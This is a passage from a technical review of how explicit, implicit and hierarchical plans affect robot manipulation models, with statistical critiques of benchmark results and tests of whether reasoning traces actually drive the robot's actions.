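| Predicted image | 72.5 (+6.5) | 67.5 (+1.5) | 71.7 (+5.7) |
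| Text and marks | 66.7 (+0.7) | 42.7 (−23.3) | 71.5 (+5.5) |
| Text and image | 73.3 (+7.3) | 56.7 (−9.3) | 72.0 (+6.0) |
| Marks and image | 71.0 (+5.0) | 56.7 (−9.3) | 73.7 (+7.7) |
| All three | 71.7 (+5.7) | 50.7 (−15.3) | 74.2 (+8.2) |

Averaged over the seven rows, explicit planning scores 55.3%, well below implicit planning (70.6%) and the Hierarchical model (70.8%). Only the predicted image on its own still scores well under explicit planning, at 67.5%, and adding any other plan to it lowers the score by more than 10 points.

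Gao and colleagues conclude that visually grounded plans (marks and predicted images) beat text. They average the gains from marks and predicted images, which gives +5.75 in implicit planning, compared with +2.0 for text, and +4.35 in the Hierarchical model, compared with −2.5 for text. This comparison leaves out explicit planning, where marks score 8 points below text. Across all three columns of the table, the average difference between marks and text is almost zero. The results therefore favour predicted images over text, but they don't show whether marks are better or worse than text.

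The study also concludes that the Hierarchical model makes better use of several plans at once. This holds for three of the four combinations, but implicit planning does slightly better with text and a predicted image.

### Which differences exceed the noise

A success rate p measured over n runs has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.7 this comes to about 10 points for 20 runs and 3 points for 200. It isn't obvious which applies to VLA-OS, because one caption mentions 20 rollouts per task suite and another mentions 20 episodes per task. The scores show that it was 20 per task. Twenty runs per suite with each of three checkpoints (saved states of the network) would make 60 runs, and no number of successes out of 60 gives the reported 42.7%. Twenty runs per task would make 600, so every score would be a multiple of one sixth of a point. Rounded to one decimal, such scores can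 only end in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8, and all 21 scores in the table do.

Each checkpoint therefore had 200 runs, and its score has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, so only differences of about 9 points or more are worth taking seriously. Pooling the three checkpoints would lower that threshold to about 5 points, but this is optimistic because the checkpoints presumably come from a single training run, and the pooled figure does not include variation between training runs.

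Under the cautious threshold, the losses from explicit planning with marks, with text and marks, and with all three plans count as real, and the two losses of 9.3 points are borderline. None of the gains is large enough to count. Under the optimistic threshold, most of the gains above 5 points count as real, including those from predicted images in the implicit and Hierarchical models. The effects of text in those models (+2.0 and −2.5 points) are too small to count under either threshold.

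Predicted images outperform text by 4.5, 7.0 and 8.2 points in the three columns, an average of 6.6 with a conservative standard error of 2.7. Because the direction is the same each time, the columns together give stronger evidence of an advantage than any single cell does, although they are not fully independent because the Hierarchical planner derives from the Integrated one.

Two further reasons to discount the gains concern how scores were selected. First, Gao and colleagues report the average of the three best checkpoints. They probably picked these by success on the test tasks, which would make all scores, including the baseline, somewhat too high. Second, they carried the best row of each paradigm into their later experiments. The highest of seven noisy scores tends to benefit from luck, so the paper's headline gains of +7.3 and +8.2 are probably too large.

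Repeated evaluations can also vary by more than this formula predicts. *ServoVLA LIBERO*, the model card for a small robot model and not a very careful source, reports scores of 75.6%, 79.15% and 69.25% from re-evaluating one checkpoint with three different random seeds. With 2,000 runs per evaluation, sampling error alone should produce differences of only a few points.

### Why generating the plan first did worse

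Gao and colleagues mainly blame accumulated error. They estimate that a plan takes roughly 2,000 tokens and an action takes 8, and each plan token depends on those before it. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a mistake that matters, the action would contain such a mistake in 0.8% of cases and the plan in 86%.

The real plans may be shorter than the one in the example. On their project page, Gao and colleagues write that the text and marks heads, which produce one token per run, run several hundred times per plan. In the example, a 700-token plan would still have a 50% chance of containing a mistake. The coarse-to-fine generator for predicted images runs only seven times, which would explain why explicit planning doesn't reduce performance with predicted images. But length can't be the whole explanation, because marks take slightly less time to generate than text but lose far more performance.

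The study's other explanation is that the explicit model's action head gets no raw images or words with which to correct a bad plan. This can explain why the model fails to recover, but it cannot cause the fall in performance, because the ActionOnly and implicit models don't give their action heads raw images either, and they do well. A more likely contributor is that the explicit action head reads vectors from every layer of the planning head, so a planning error can disturb its computation at many points. The action head probably also saw mostly correct plans during training, since next-token training supplies the correct earlier tokens.

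The baseline and the explicit model are also trained separately, so a gap between them can come from differences in what they learned as well as from the plan's effect at run time. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises this objection to comparisons between models trained to think before acting and models that were not.

Gao and colleagues rightly limit their finding to models trained from scratch. When Zhong and colleagues added explicit draft movements to a stronger model, average success rose from 96.9% to 98.3%, though the high baseline left little room for improvement. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a model with written reasoning scored 93.0% on LIBERO, and 92.7% when the researchers emptied the reasoning.

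*ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports a benefit from combining explicit text and images, the combination that lost 9.3 points in VLA-OS. Its model generates reasoning in text, then an image of the future, then more text about how to get there. Removing the second round of text reduced overall success on real tasks from 85.0% to 70.0%. On one task, making breakfast, success fell from 70% to 45%, though with 20 trials per task that is only five fewer successes. Unlike the models in VLA-OS, this model had been through more than one stage of training before the final one.

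*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* reports that, in both driving and manipulation, explicit reasoning helped models built on weaker foundations and became neutral or harmful as the models got stronger. By that pattern, the VLA-OS model, a small model trained from scratch on 500 demonstrations, should have benefited from it, but it performed worse. Model strength clearly isn't the only factor that determines whether explicit reasoning helps.

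### Does the ranking of plan types hold up?

*RoboInter1.5* comes closest to repeating the study, with far more varied scenes and a planner trained on a large set of planning questions. Its main test is open-loop, meaning that the model predicts actions for recorded situations and no robot moves. The score measures how often the predictions fall within a set distance of the recorded actions, averaged over four such distances and 100,000 time steps.

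| Model in RoboInter1.5 | Open-loop score |
|---|---|
| No planner training | 0.309 |
| Implicit | 0.322 |
| Explicit | 0.334 |
| Separate planner, marks drawn on the image | 0.344 |
| Separate planner, plan as text | 0.354 |
| Separate action model, correct plans supplied | 0.386 |

Explicit planning beats implicit planning in this open-loop test, the reverse of the VLA-OS result. But small errors cannot build up in an open-loop test, because each prediction starts from a fresh recorded situation. On a real arm, with 15 trials for each of four tasks, the implicit model did better on familiar setups (77.3% against 68.3%) and the explicit model did better on unfamiliar ones (60.0% against 58.3%). Neither gap is strong evidence of a difference, since the first is about nine points with a standard error of eight and the second amounts to a single trial. Planner training made a clearer difference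 on unfamiliar setups, where the model without it scored only 38.3%.

The text plan scores slightly higher than the drawn marks in this table. Both can contain boxes and gripper paths, so this result, which also seems to contradict VLA-OS, compares two ways of writing down the same positions. *RoboInter1.5* also tested the contents separately by adding correct annotations one after another and scoring the predictions at a tolerance of 0.05. The score was 36.1% with no plan. Subtask and skill labels together added 0.7 points, object and gripper boxes 3.5, the grasp region 0.5 and the gripper's path 5.6.

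So positions help, but the names of steps add little. This fits the VLA-OS results, which favor visual plans, although whether the plan contains coordinates that the action network can use matters more than whether it consists of pictures or words. The test also unfairly favors the path, because a correct path is very close to the movement that the model has to predict, and no planner supplies a perfect one at run time.

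*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) reports a similar result. Its written plan has separate fields for the task, the visual scene and the robot's motion. Removing the scene field hurt performance most, and removing the motion field hurt it least, presumably because the action head could infer part of the motion without it. By contrast, the path in *RoboInter1.5*, which was correct by construction, had a large effect.

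The first-place ranking of predicted images is less certain. *RoboInter1.5* gave its action head features of future images. Even features of the true future images raised the score at the same tolerance only from 34.3% to 35.8%, and from 35.7% to 36.4% after more training. Features predicted by an ordinary video model lowered the score. These experiments used a different setup from the ones with marks, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. Still, predicted images may owe much of their lead on the ten simulated tasks to the simulator, where backgrounds are fixed and the next frame is easy to predict.

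VLA-OS has no latent plans, and Gao and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap by listing latent actions among the designs they did not cover. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026), which converts both written reasoning and predictions of the future scene into hidden vectors, would be a natural addition to the table. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) compares latent and language plans in a controlled test on a much smaller scale. It trains one action model on a two-cube task, with several command channels that can be switched off separately. One language channel had 12% more trainable parameters than the latent channel, so that any advantage of the latent plan over it could not be due to having more parameters. The latent plan steered the arm, whereas with the most capable language channel the arm could do the task but largely ignored which command it had received. One task isn't enough to rank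 latent plans, but sharing one action model makes the comparison stricter than in VLA-OS, which trains a new action head for every plan type.

### Other tasks, disturbed scenes and forgetting

Gao and colleagues compared the paradigms on five more sets of tasks. The Integrated model uses implicit planning. Each planning model uses the plan types that worked best for it on LIBERO-Long, except that Gao and colleagues left out predicted images for the two-armed tasks. Scores are again success rates in percent.

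| Tasks | ActionOnly | Integrated | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 66.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| The Colosseum (simulated, with depth cameras) | 34.4 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| Jeans, handkerchief and rope (real arm) | 28.5 | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| FurnitureBench (assembly) | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| DexArt (robot hand) | 45.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| PerAct2 (two arms) | 21.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| The Colosseum with disturbances | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

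Most of these gains are too small to trust on their own. The real arm was tested on three tasks with 20 runs each, so an overall score near 30% has a standard error of 6 points. But both planning models beat the baseline in every row, which would be surprising if planning had no effect. Neither planning model is clearly better than the other.

The claim that the Hierarchical model generalises best rests on the last row. The models were trained on undisturbed scenes, and the test changed colours, textures, object sizes, lighting, camera positions and more. None of them coped with the disturbances in practice, as all lost about four fifths of their success. Even with three checkpoints pooled over the benchmark's 20 tasks, the gap of 1.3 points between 6.1 and 7.4 has a standard error of about one point.

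Pretraining only the planning parts on a larger set of 90 tasks added 5.8 points to the Integrated model and 5.6 to the Hierarchical one. This is probably the most useful result for a developer, since plan labels don't require a robot. But the ActionOnly model had no comparable run, so part of the gain may come from the backbone seeing more robot scenes.

Planning has a drawback when a robot learns tasks one after another. In this test, the models learned the ten LIBERO-Long tasks in sequence, without any method for preserving older skills. Forward transfer is the average success on a new task while the model is learning it, and forgetting is the average drop in success on that task afterward.

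| Model | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| ActionOnly | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Integrated | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The planning models learn new tasks slightly better but forget old ones faster. In the Integrated model, forgetting is highest with text plans (0.47, against 0.40 for marks and 0.39 for predicted images). The paper combines learning and forgetting into an overall score, which is higher for the planning models (0.29 and 0.32, against 0.25). But by the paper's formulas, a model with 0.71 for learning and 0.32 for forgetting should score at least 0.39 overall, so the combined scores are best disregarded.

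It is also unclear whether these findings carry over to larger models. The study used fewer than 10,000 demonstrations in all. With 4,500 of them, larger backbones did not improve performance, and it dropped once the backbone exceeded 3 billion parameters. The plan types might well rank differently in a commercial model trained on far more data.

### Training cost and speed

In the Hierarchical model, inference takes about 1.9 seconds with a text plan, 1.8 seconds with marks and 0.1 seconds with a predicted image. If a robot takes 20 commands per second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 seconds, so only the image planner could run for every chunk without making the robot wait. Training is also slowest with text, at 5.4 seconds per step, compared with 3.9 with marks and 1.7 with predicted images.

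*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes goal images as rich but computationally demanding to generate. This may hold for some generators and not others. The image head in VLA-OS needs only seven runs, but generating the 1,024 tokens of a CoT-VLA picture one at a time would take longer than generating most text plans.

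Generating marks can also take much less computation if the plan is short. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), a plan of seven waypoints for a LIBERO task takes 57 consecutive passes through a backbone of 2 billion parameters, one to read the input and eight for each waypoint. The paper still treats this many passes as a problem to solve.

A designer can also let the planner run less often than the action network. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites HiRT, in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast action policy. HiRT doubled the control frequency and raised success on moving targets and other dynamic tasks from 48% to 75%, while success on static tasks stayed about the same. With a slower planner, the action network may be working from an old plan, so the survey recommends tracking the age of each subgoal.

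### Separating bad plans from bad execution

When a robot fails, either the plan or the execution may be at fault, and a success rate doesn't distinguish them. Gao and colleagues therefore split each LIBERO-Long task into subtasks by hand and reset the simulator to the start of each one. From there they measure two things:

Decomposition Score = (1/T) · Σ I(pₜ)

Instruction Following Score = (1/T) · Σ S(aₜ)

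Both sums run over the T subtasks. I(pₜ) is 1 if the model's plan for subtask t is correct and 0 otherwise. S(aₜ) is 1 if the action network completes subtask t when given the correct plan from the annotations instead of the model's own plan.

Putting cream cheese and butter in a basket involves four subtasks: pick up the cream cheese, place it in the basket, pick up the butter, and place it in the basket. If the planner gets three right but chooses the milk instead of the butter in the third, the Decomposition Score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the arm completes all four when given the correct plan each time, the Instruction Following Score is 4/4 = 1. The fault is then in the planner, so more practice at grasping would not help, just as better plans would not help if the scores were reversed.

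| Plan | Decomposition, implicit | Decomposition, Hierarchical | Instruction Following, Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Image marks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Predicted image | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

In the Hierarchical model on LIBERO, planning scores lower than execution for text (0.81 against 0.84) and for marks (0.86 against 0.93). Execution scores lower only for predicted images. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict the claim in its introduction that execution is consistently harder than planning on LIBERO, whatever the plan type.

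Gao and colleagues also conclude that the Hierarchical model plans better than the Integrated one. The differences are 2 or 3 points, and extra training could easily account for them, since the Hierarchical planner is the Integrated planner after additional training on plans. The ranking of plan types by Decomposition Score is also hard to interpret, because a predicted picture may count as correct even if the gripper is slightly out of place, while a text plan has eight fields that can be wrong.

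The Instruction Following Score is more informative about the plan types, since all three plans are correct by construction. Marks score highest, at 0.93, and text scores lowest, at 0.84. The score measures how easily the action network can carry out a correct plan, and the success rates measure how useful a plan type is for the task, but neither measures whether the plan caused the movement.

At the start of the third subtask, for example, the cream cheese is already in the basket and the butter is still on the table, and the instruction mentions both items. An action network that ignored its plan and used only the image and the instruction would also reach for the butter, and it would get a full score for following the plan. The Hierarchical action network receives both the image and the instruction. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* points out that ordinary training does not force such a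 network to base its actions on its plan.

The whole-task results give some reason to suspect that the robot acts without its plan. If it needed a correct text plan and correct execution at each of four subtasks, and errors were independent, it would succeed in (0.81 × 0.84)⁴, or 21%, of runs. The measured rate is 63.5%. This gap doesn't prove the suspicion, because errors may cluster in a few difficult tasks, and a planner that starts a subtask badly may correct itself a moment later. Testing it would require repeating the Instruction Following test with the plan left empty, and again with a plan for the milk.

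## Finding out whether the plan is needed when the robot runs

Learning to write plans may improve a model's backbone, and reading the plan may help the robot choose each action as it moves. To separate these effects, researchers train a model on plans, run it without them, and compare success and speed. If the model still does better than one that never saw plans, the gain came from training on plans, not from using them at run time. In VLA-OS, implicit planning did better than explicit planning, which hints at such a gain, but the paper compared networks that had been trained separately.

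A cleaner version of the test uses a single network and switches its trace on and off. The network first has to learn to act without a trace, usually through reasoning dropout, which omits some or all of the trace from a random share of the training examples. The network then learns both to write a trace before acting and to act immediately.

### Three reasons why plans might help

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) proposed three hypotheses. Writing traces may give the network better internal representations, make the movements easier to learn, or simply give the network more computation per decision. They built training recipes to isolate each hypothesis and tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tabletop tasks, using a 1-billion-parameter model. They ran each policy 13,500 times, a third in the standard scenes, a third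 with objects moved beyond their usual starting areas, and a third with distracting objects also added.

| Recipe | Hypothesis | Before each action, the model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data | (baseline) | acts directly | 67.4% |
| Full embodied chain of thought | all three | writes a trace | 76.6% |
| Reasoning dropout | representations | acts directly | 76.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | representations | acts directly | 72.8% |
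| Reasoning co-training | representations | acts directly | 69.3% |
| Scaffolding | easier learning | acts directly | 70.3% |
| Filler tokens (100, 200 or 300) | more computation | reads filler | 63.9%, 63.7%, 63.4% |

**Better representations.** If learning to locate a drawer handle makes the backbone's vectors more useful, the benefit should remain when the model writes nothing. Reasoning pre-training, in which the model first learns only to write traces and then only to act, added 5.4 points to the baseline. Its 100,000 extra training steps probably don't explain the gain, because some policies did almost as well with half the usual number of steps. Co-training, which mixes reasoning and action examples from the start, added only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained network learns reasoning and acting in largely separate parameters, but they haven't checked this inside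 the network. Overall, the results support the better-representations hypothesis.

**Easier learning.** A network might first learn to turn "move left" into a leftward movement, and only later learn to work out the movement from the image. The scaffolding recipe supplies traces as input during training, with dropout, but never trains the model to write them. It added 2.9 points, which only weakly supports this explanation. Reasoning dropout differs from scaffolding only in that the model also learns to write the traces, and it reached 76.4%. So most of the benefit depends on learning to produce the reasoning.

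**More computation.** A trace could help by lengthening the sequence that the network processes before it acts, which gives it more computation. To add computation without adding content, Chen and colleagues inserted between 50 and 350 copies of a meaningless token during training, and a fixed number at run time. Success fell by about 4 points, and they conclude that a lack of computation does not limit the model.

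The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Every filler token starts from the same vector, so the network cannot write down an intermediate result and build on it, as it can with words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. LIBERO-90 is also a poor benchmark for this test because it leaves little for extra computation to improve. Even real traces add almost nothing there at run time. The gap between full embodied chain of thought and reasoning dropout is 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.5.

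The results on a real arm were different. Chen and colleagues compared four policies built on OpenVLA, with 111 runs each, on tasks that included unfamiliar objects and positions. The standard model succeeded in 50.5% of runs, and the model using full embodied chain of thought succeeded in 77.5%. The reasoning model, released by Zawalski and colleagues, can also act without a trace because many of its training examples lacked one. With the trace switched off, its success rate fell to 60.4%. This 17-point drop has a standard error of about 6, so the trace did matter here. But the pre-trained policy reached 69.4% without writing a trace, a gain of 19 points over the standard model, compared with 27 for full reasoning.

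Removing the trace also makes the robot much faster. Chen and colleagues report a speedup of about three times, but they compared an optimised reasoning model on an H100 graphics card with an unoptimised standard model on an RTX 4090. When both models run unoptimised on the RTX 4090, the reasoning model makes 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second and the standard model makes 3 to 4, so the standard model is at least six times as fast.

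### ERVLA: a large model trained to act without its trace

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) applies reasoning dropout on a much larger scale. Its model, ERVLA, learned from 978,743 recordings, or nearly 2,600 hours, with traces that have four groups of fields:

- Understanding: the goal of the task.
- Grounding: boxes around the visible objects, given separately for each camera.
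- Planning: the list of steps, the current subtask and the reason for it.
- Acting: a description such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", the gripper's position, and its path over the next moments.

As in Zawalski and colleagues' traces, the movement descriptions come from what the robot did next in the recording. In a separate test with a model that outputs actions as tokens, the movement description alone raised the score by 4.1 points on VLABench, a benchmark with unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. The goal alone lowered the score by 1.2 points.

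Each of ERVLA's training examples has a tag that controls whether the model writes a reasoning trace, which it does with a probability of one half. The action predictor, which uses flow matching, reads keys and values from every layer of the backbone, but only for the images, the instruction and any trace. The backbone also learns to propose five candidate action chunks through extra query tokens, which the designers hide from the action predictor so that it cannot copy from them. The trace can therefore affect the robot's movement directly when it is switched on, but when it is off, reasoning can affect the movement only through what the backbone learned in training.

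ERVLA, trained with traces but tested without them, scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus and 53.2% on VLABench. The same design trained without traces scored 70.8% and 40.9%. Training with traces therefore brought large gains, but the paper gives no scores for the finished model with its trace switched on, so it doesn't show whether writing the trace at run time would have raised the scores further, lowered them or made no difference.

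*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* bases its case against traces at run time mainly on models that write a trace and then output actions as tokens. After the training data for such a model grew from one source to four, its VLABench scores were up to 3.6 points below those of a model without any pre-training. The paper attributes this to errors in the trace that carry over into the action. But these models also produce actions differently from ERVLA, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the trace.

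Reasoning dropout also changes what a model learns. A model pre-trained on automatically generated object boxes, which jump between similar frames, scored 6.1 points lower on VLABench than a model without traces. With dropout, the gap was only 1.0 point. A removal test on a model trained with dropout may therefore provide little evidence about a model that had a trace in every example.

### Cutting one connection

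Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, object that earlier removal tests changed too many things at once. In their view, the comparison in the ERVLA paper also changed how the model outputs actions, and that of Chen and colleagues also changed the mixture of training data. Their own study, from NVIDIA, trains two models on identical sequences with a single difference, which is whether the action head can read the trace. With o for the observation and z for the trace, the two policies are

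explicit reasoning: π(a | o, z)

TacitVLA: π(a | o)

Both backbones learn to write the trace. Lu and colleagues report that TacitVLA matched the explicit model on all four of their benchmarks, which cover robot arms and driving. It also responded up to 3.4 times faster, since its actions don't have to wait for the text. They say it can match the explicit model because the trace z is generated from o alone and the action head already has access to o, so reading the trace adds computation but no information.

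TacitVLA can still write a trace for an operator to read, but by design the trace cannot influence the current action. It may describe the movement correctly, because the same backbone produces both, but the operator could not change that movement by editing the trace. The faster design therefore removes one of the main reasons for having a readable plan.

### What a removal test can establish

Suppose a robot picks up the bowl in 90 of 100 runs, whether or not it writes a trace. The trace isn't necessary for this task, but it may still influence the action when it is present. If someone changes "bowl" to "plate" in the trace, the arm might go to the plate, even though the image alone would have led it to the bowl. The removal test can't detect this influence because it only compares the model's own trace with no trace. Similarly, the TacitVLA result shows that a model can learn to work without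 reading its trace, but it doesn't show that the explicit model's trace has no effect on its actions.

A drop in success after removing the trace is also ambiguous. A network that has always had 300 tokens of text between the instruction and the action may fail without them because it lacks their content or because the input looks unfamiliar. Replacing the trace with filler text of the same length controls for this by removing only the content.

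| Without a trace | With filler of equal length | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Success holds | (not needed) | The trace is not necessary, though it may have influence when present |
| Success falls | Success holds | The shorter input caused the loss, and the content is not necessary |
| Success falls | Success falls | The content may be necessary, or the filler may be unfamiliar as well |

The last row is a serious problem in practice. In *Plug-and-Think*, Wei, Wen and colleagues added text to the instructions of OpenVLA, which had not been trained on plans. They used the four standard LIBERO suites.

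| Text added to the instruction | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| Subgoals in plain language | 77.55% |
| The same subgoals before clean-up, with numbering and irregular punctuation | 49.13% |
| Random characters, equal length | 31.65% |
| Unrelated action words, equal length | 23.0% |
| Full plan with objects, relations and tags | 0.0% |

With the subgoals, the model scored about 5 points higher than with no added text and 46 points higher than with random characters. The random characters account for about 40 points of the second difference because they lowered the score, so that comparison alone would overstate how much the subgoals' content helps. Format alone can have a similar effect, since the subgoals scored 28 points lower before Wei and colleagues cleaned them up. A success rate of zero after a change to the plan therefore doesn't prove that the model needs the plan's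 content.

A better control would train one network on three kinds of example, with real traces, with no trace and with filler, so that none of them is unfamiliar at run time. Chen and colleagues did train on filler, but in separate models that had no reasoning data. (Researchers have also run DeepThinkVLA, a model that reasons in text, without its trace and with gibberish in its place, and those results belong with the editing tests in the next section. Driving models have removal tests of their own.)

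### Tasks that do need a plan at run time

The real-arm experiment by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that a robot sometimes needs its trace, because both conditions used the same network. The results differ by task type. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task type | Trace on | Trace off |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 38 of 44 | 30 of 44 |
| Target placed high up | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
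| Left and right | 23 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 18 of 27 | 11 of 27 |

Without the trace, the robot mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle, mistakes that the trace's boxes and movement lines could plausibly prevent. It did as well on tasks involving left and right without the trace as with it, whereas an unfamiliar input format should have lowered success on every type of task. This suggests that the missing content caused at least part of the loss, although the groups are small and no control replaced the trace with filler. Success also fell on familiar tasks, from 86% to 68%, so the novelty of the tasks doesn't fully explain the loss either.

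Pre-training on traces replaced some, but not all, of this run-time reasoning. When the robot had to move a watermelon, a toothbrush or a screw, the pre-trained policy succeeded in 14 of 18 runs without using a trace, compared with 12 of 18 for the full reasoning model. When it had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the pre-trained policy failed all nine times, while the reasoning model succeeded six times.

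*ICLR* (2026) reports similar evidence from a robot that learns a new task from demonstrations given as input. On a task it had not been trained on, putting a toy hedgehog in a red box, the model did worst without its trace and best with a new trace at every step. Writing a trace only every eighth step worked about as well and was roughly eight times faster. The test covered one task with ten runs per setting, so it only weakly suggests that a robot can need a plan without needing a new one for every action.

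The argument for a plan is different when a task requires memory. If a robot has to press a button four times, the current image doesn't show how many presses it has already made. In the memory tasks of Lu and colleagues, the model adds each subtask it writes to a list, and later decisions can read this list. The text then contains information that the current image lacks, so the argument that a trace adds only computation no longer applies. TacitVLA still doesn't wait for the text before acting, because it writes each new entry while the arm is moving. The delay before its next action is

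T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

where T_action is the time to compute the movement, T_reason the time to write the entry and T_exec the time the arm takes to move. If these are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, the delay is 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for a model that writes first.

On counting tasks, TacitVLA succeeded in 82.7% of runs, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier published result. Lu and colleagues' comparison model without reasoning had neither the list nor any training on traces, so their study doesn't show how much each one helped on these tasks. It also doesn't show that the memory has to be text, since stored images or hidden vectors could record the number of presses too.

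ERVLA, which ran without generating a reasoning trace, completed 96% of basic tasks on a real robot but only 38% of long tasks with several objects and steps. The paper leaves open how often a robot should refresh its reasoning during such long tasks.

Developers have responded to these mixed results in different ways. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) moves all the reasoning into training, so the robot has no trace to fall back on in an unfamiliar scene. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) keeps the trace but shortens it to the parts that help predict actions. On a real arm, this cut the time per step from over 5 seconds to about 3 and improved success, so some of the original text was evidently unnecessary. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) estimates how complex a situation is and has the robot reason only when the estimate is high. This saves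 time on easy tasks, but it works only if the estimate identifies the situations where acting directly would fail.

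## Editing the plan and watching what the robot does

Removing a trace shows whether the robot can manage without it. To find out whether the arm follows a trace that is present, a tester has to rewrite the trace, leave everything else as it was, and see where the arm goes. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness through this kind of intervention. The quantity of interest is

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o)

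i.e. the probability of the action a, given the observation o, after someone has overwritten part k of the trace with z′. The "do" separates this from runs in which the model wrote z′ of its own accord. In those runs, trace and movement may agree only because both come from the same image. Writing "move left" into the trace while the bowl stays on the right breaks that connection.

The full definition is strict. For a trace with stages z₁ to z_K, it requires

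p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z₁, …, z_{k−1}) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

The average on the right is over the later stages, which the model regenerates after the edit. The observation doesn't appear there, so the images can no longer affect the action once the plan is edited. In Foutter and colleagues' example, someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a driving model's trace. The car must then turn right, whatever the images show.

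A robot arm that finds the plate by looking at it cannot meet this standard, and nobody would want it to. Experiments on robot arms therefore use a weaker test. They check whether the action changes when the trace changes, and whether it changes in the direction the new trace describes.

A tester who edits one part of the plan has to let the model rewrite the rest of the trace or change all of it to match. Suppose the tester changes the subtask from "grasp the bowl" to "grasp the plate" but leaves the line "move left" and the bowl's coordinates below it. The trace now contradicts itself, and if the arm still goes to the bowl, it may be following the unedited lines.

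### How to run the test

A useful edit has a predictable, visible consequence. Changing "bowl" to "plate" qualifies if both are within reach, since the arm has to go to a different place. The tester saves the scene and computes two action chunks from it, one with the original trace and one with the edited one. The image, the instruction and the robot's state stay the same, and so does the starting noise if the model uses flow matching. Both traces should enter the model by the same route, so that any side effects of the route cancel out in the comparison.

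Write d for the gripper's displacement over the chunk with the original trace, d′ for its displacement with the edited trace, and u for the unit vector that points from the gripper to the plate. A simple measure of direction is then

shift towards the plate = (d′ − d) · u

If the gripper moves 1 cm towards the plate with the original trace and 4 cm with the edited one, the shift is 3 cm. A policy that ignores its trace has a shift of zero. If the edit merely disturbs the policy, the shifts will vary but should average near zero over many scenes. Counting changed actions would not distinguish such a policy from one that follows the trace.

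One chunk of actions doesn't show whether the robot completes a task, so the tester also needs to observe whole runs. Many models write a new trace for every chunk, so the tester has to repeat the edit each time or the old plan returns within a second or so. At the end of a run, it helps to check both whether the robot achieved the goal in the instruction and whether it achieved the one in the edited trace.

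An edit that makes the robot succeed is stronger evidence that the trace drives its actions than an edit that makes it fail, because almost any disturbance can cause a failure. If the robot completes a task it would otherwise have failed, and only the edited trace contained the necessary information, the robot must have used the trace.

### Corrected traces in 2024

Zawalski and colleagues reported the first result of this stronger kind, using the human corrections to a trace described earlier. They chose the three tasks on which their model did worst: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that is not yellow. Without help, the robot succeeded in 32% of runs. Success rose to 80% when an operator made one remark per run, such as "release the mushroom now!", which was worked into the trace and kept there for five steps.

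The remark could affect the arm's movement only through the trace, because the image and the instruction stayed the same. This is good evidence that the trace influenced the movement. Zawalski and colleagues also had ChatGPT work the remarks into the instructions for two models without traces, OpenVLA and the much larger RT-2-X, but neither improved as much.

The 48-point gain combines the trace's influence with the operator's better eyesight and timing, since the operator knew where the screwdriver was and chose when to intervene. It therefore doesn't measure how strongly the arm follows its trace. The experiment also used the tasks with the lowest scores, so a second round would probably have gone a little better anyway. A sham intervention that interrupted the run but left the trace unchanged would have isolated the contribution of the new text. A deliberately wrong correction would also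 have done this, by showing whether the arm followed it too.

### DeepThinkVLA

Two studies from 2026 edited the traces of the same model, DeepThinkVLA, and reached rather different conclusions. Yin, Lin and colleagues (*DeepThinkVLA*, 2025) built the 2.9-billion-parameter model from the public weights of π0-FAST because they suspected that many robots' traces don't affect their actions. The model writes its trace one token at a time, then computes a chunk of ten actions in parallel. While computing the actions, it can attend to the whole trace, the instruction and the images. The trace can therefore influence the actions, but the model can also bypass it and rely on the instruction and images.

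Training has two stages. The model first imitates demonstrations with traces, which a large vision-language model wrote for the key moments and a smaller one for the frames in between. It then practises in simulation. Several runs of the same task form a group, and every token in run i, whether it belongs to the trace or to an action, receives the same credit

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ depends on whether the run succeeded and whether the trace had the right format. If six of eight runs succeed and all have the right format, each token in a successful run gets +0.58 and each token in a failed run gets −1.73.

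The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the trace causally affects the outcome, though Yin and colleagues believe this second stage establishes that link. The formula rewards a trace for appearing in a successful run, even if the arm would have succeeded with any other trace, and it includes no reward for the trace's content.

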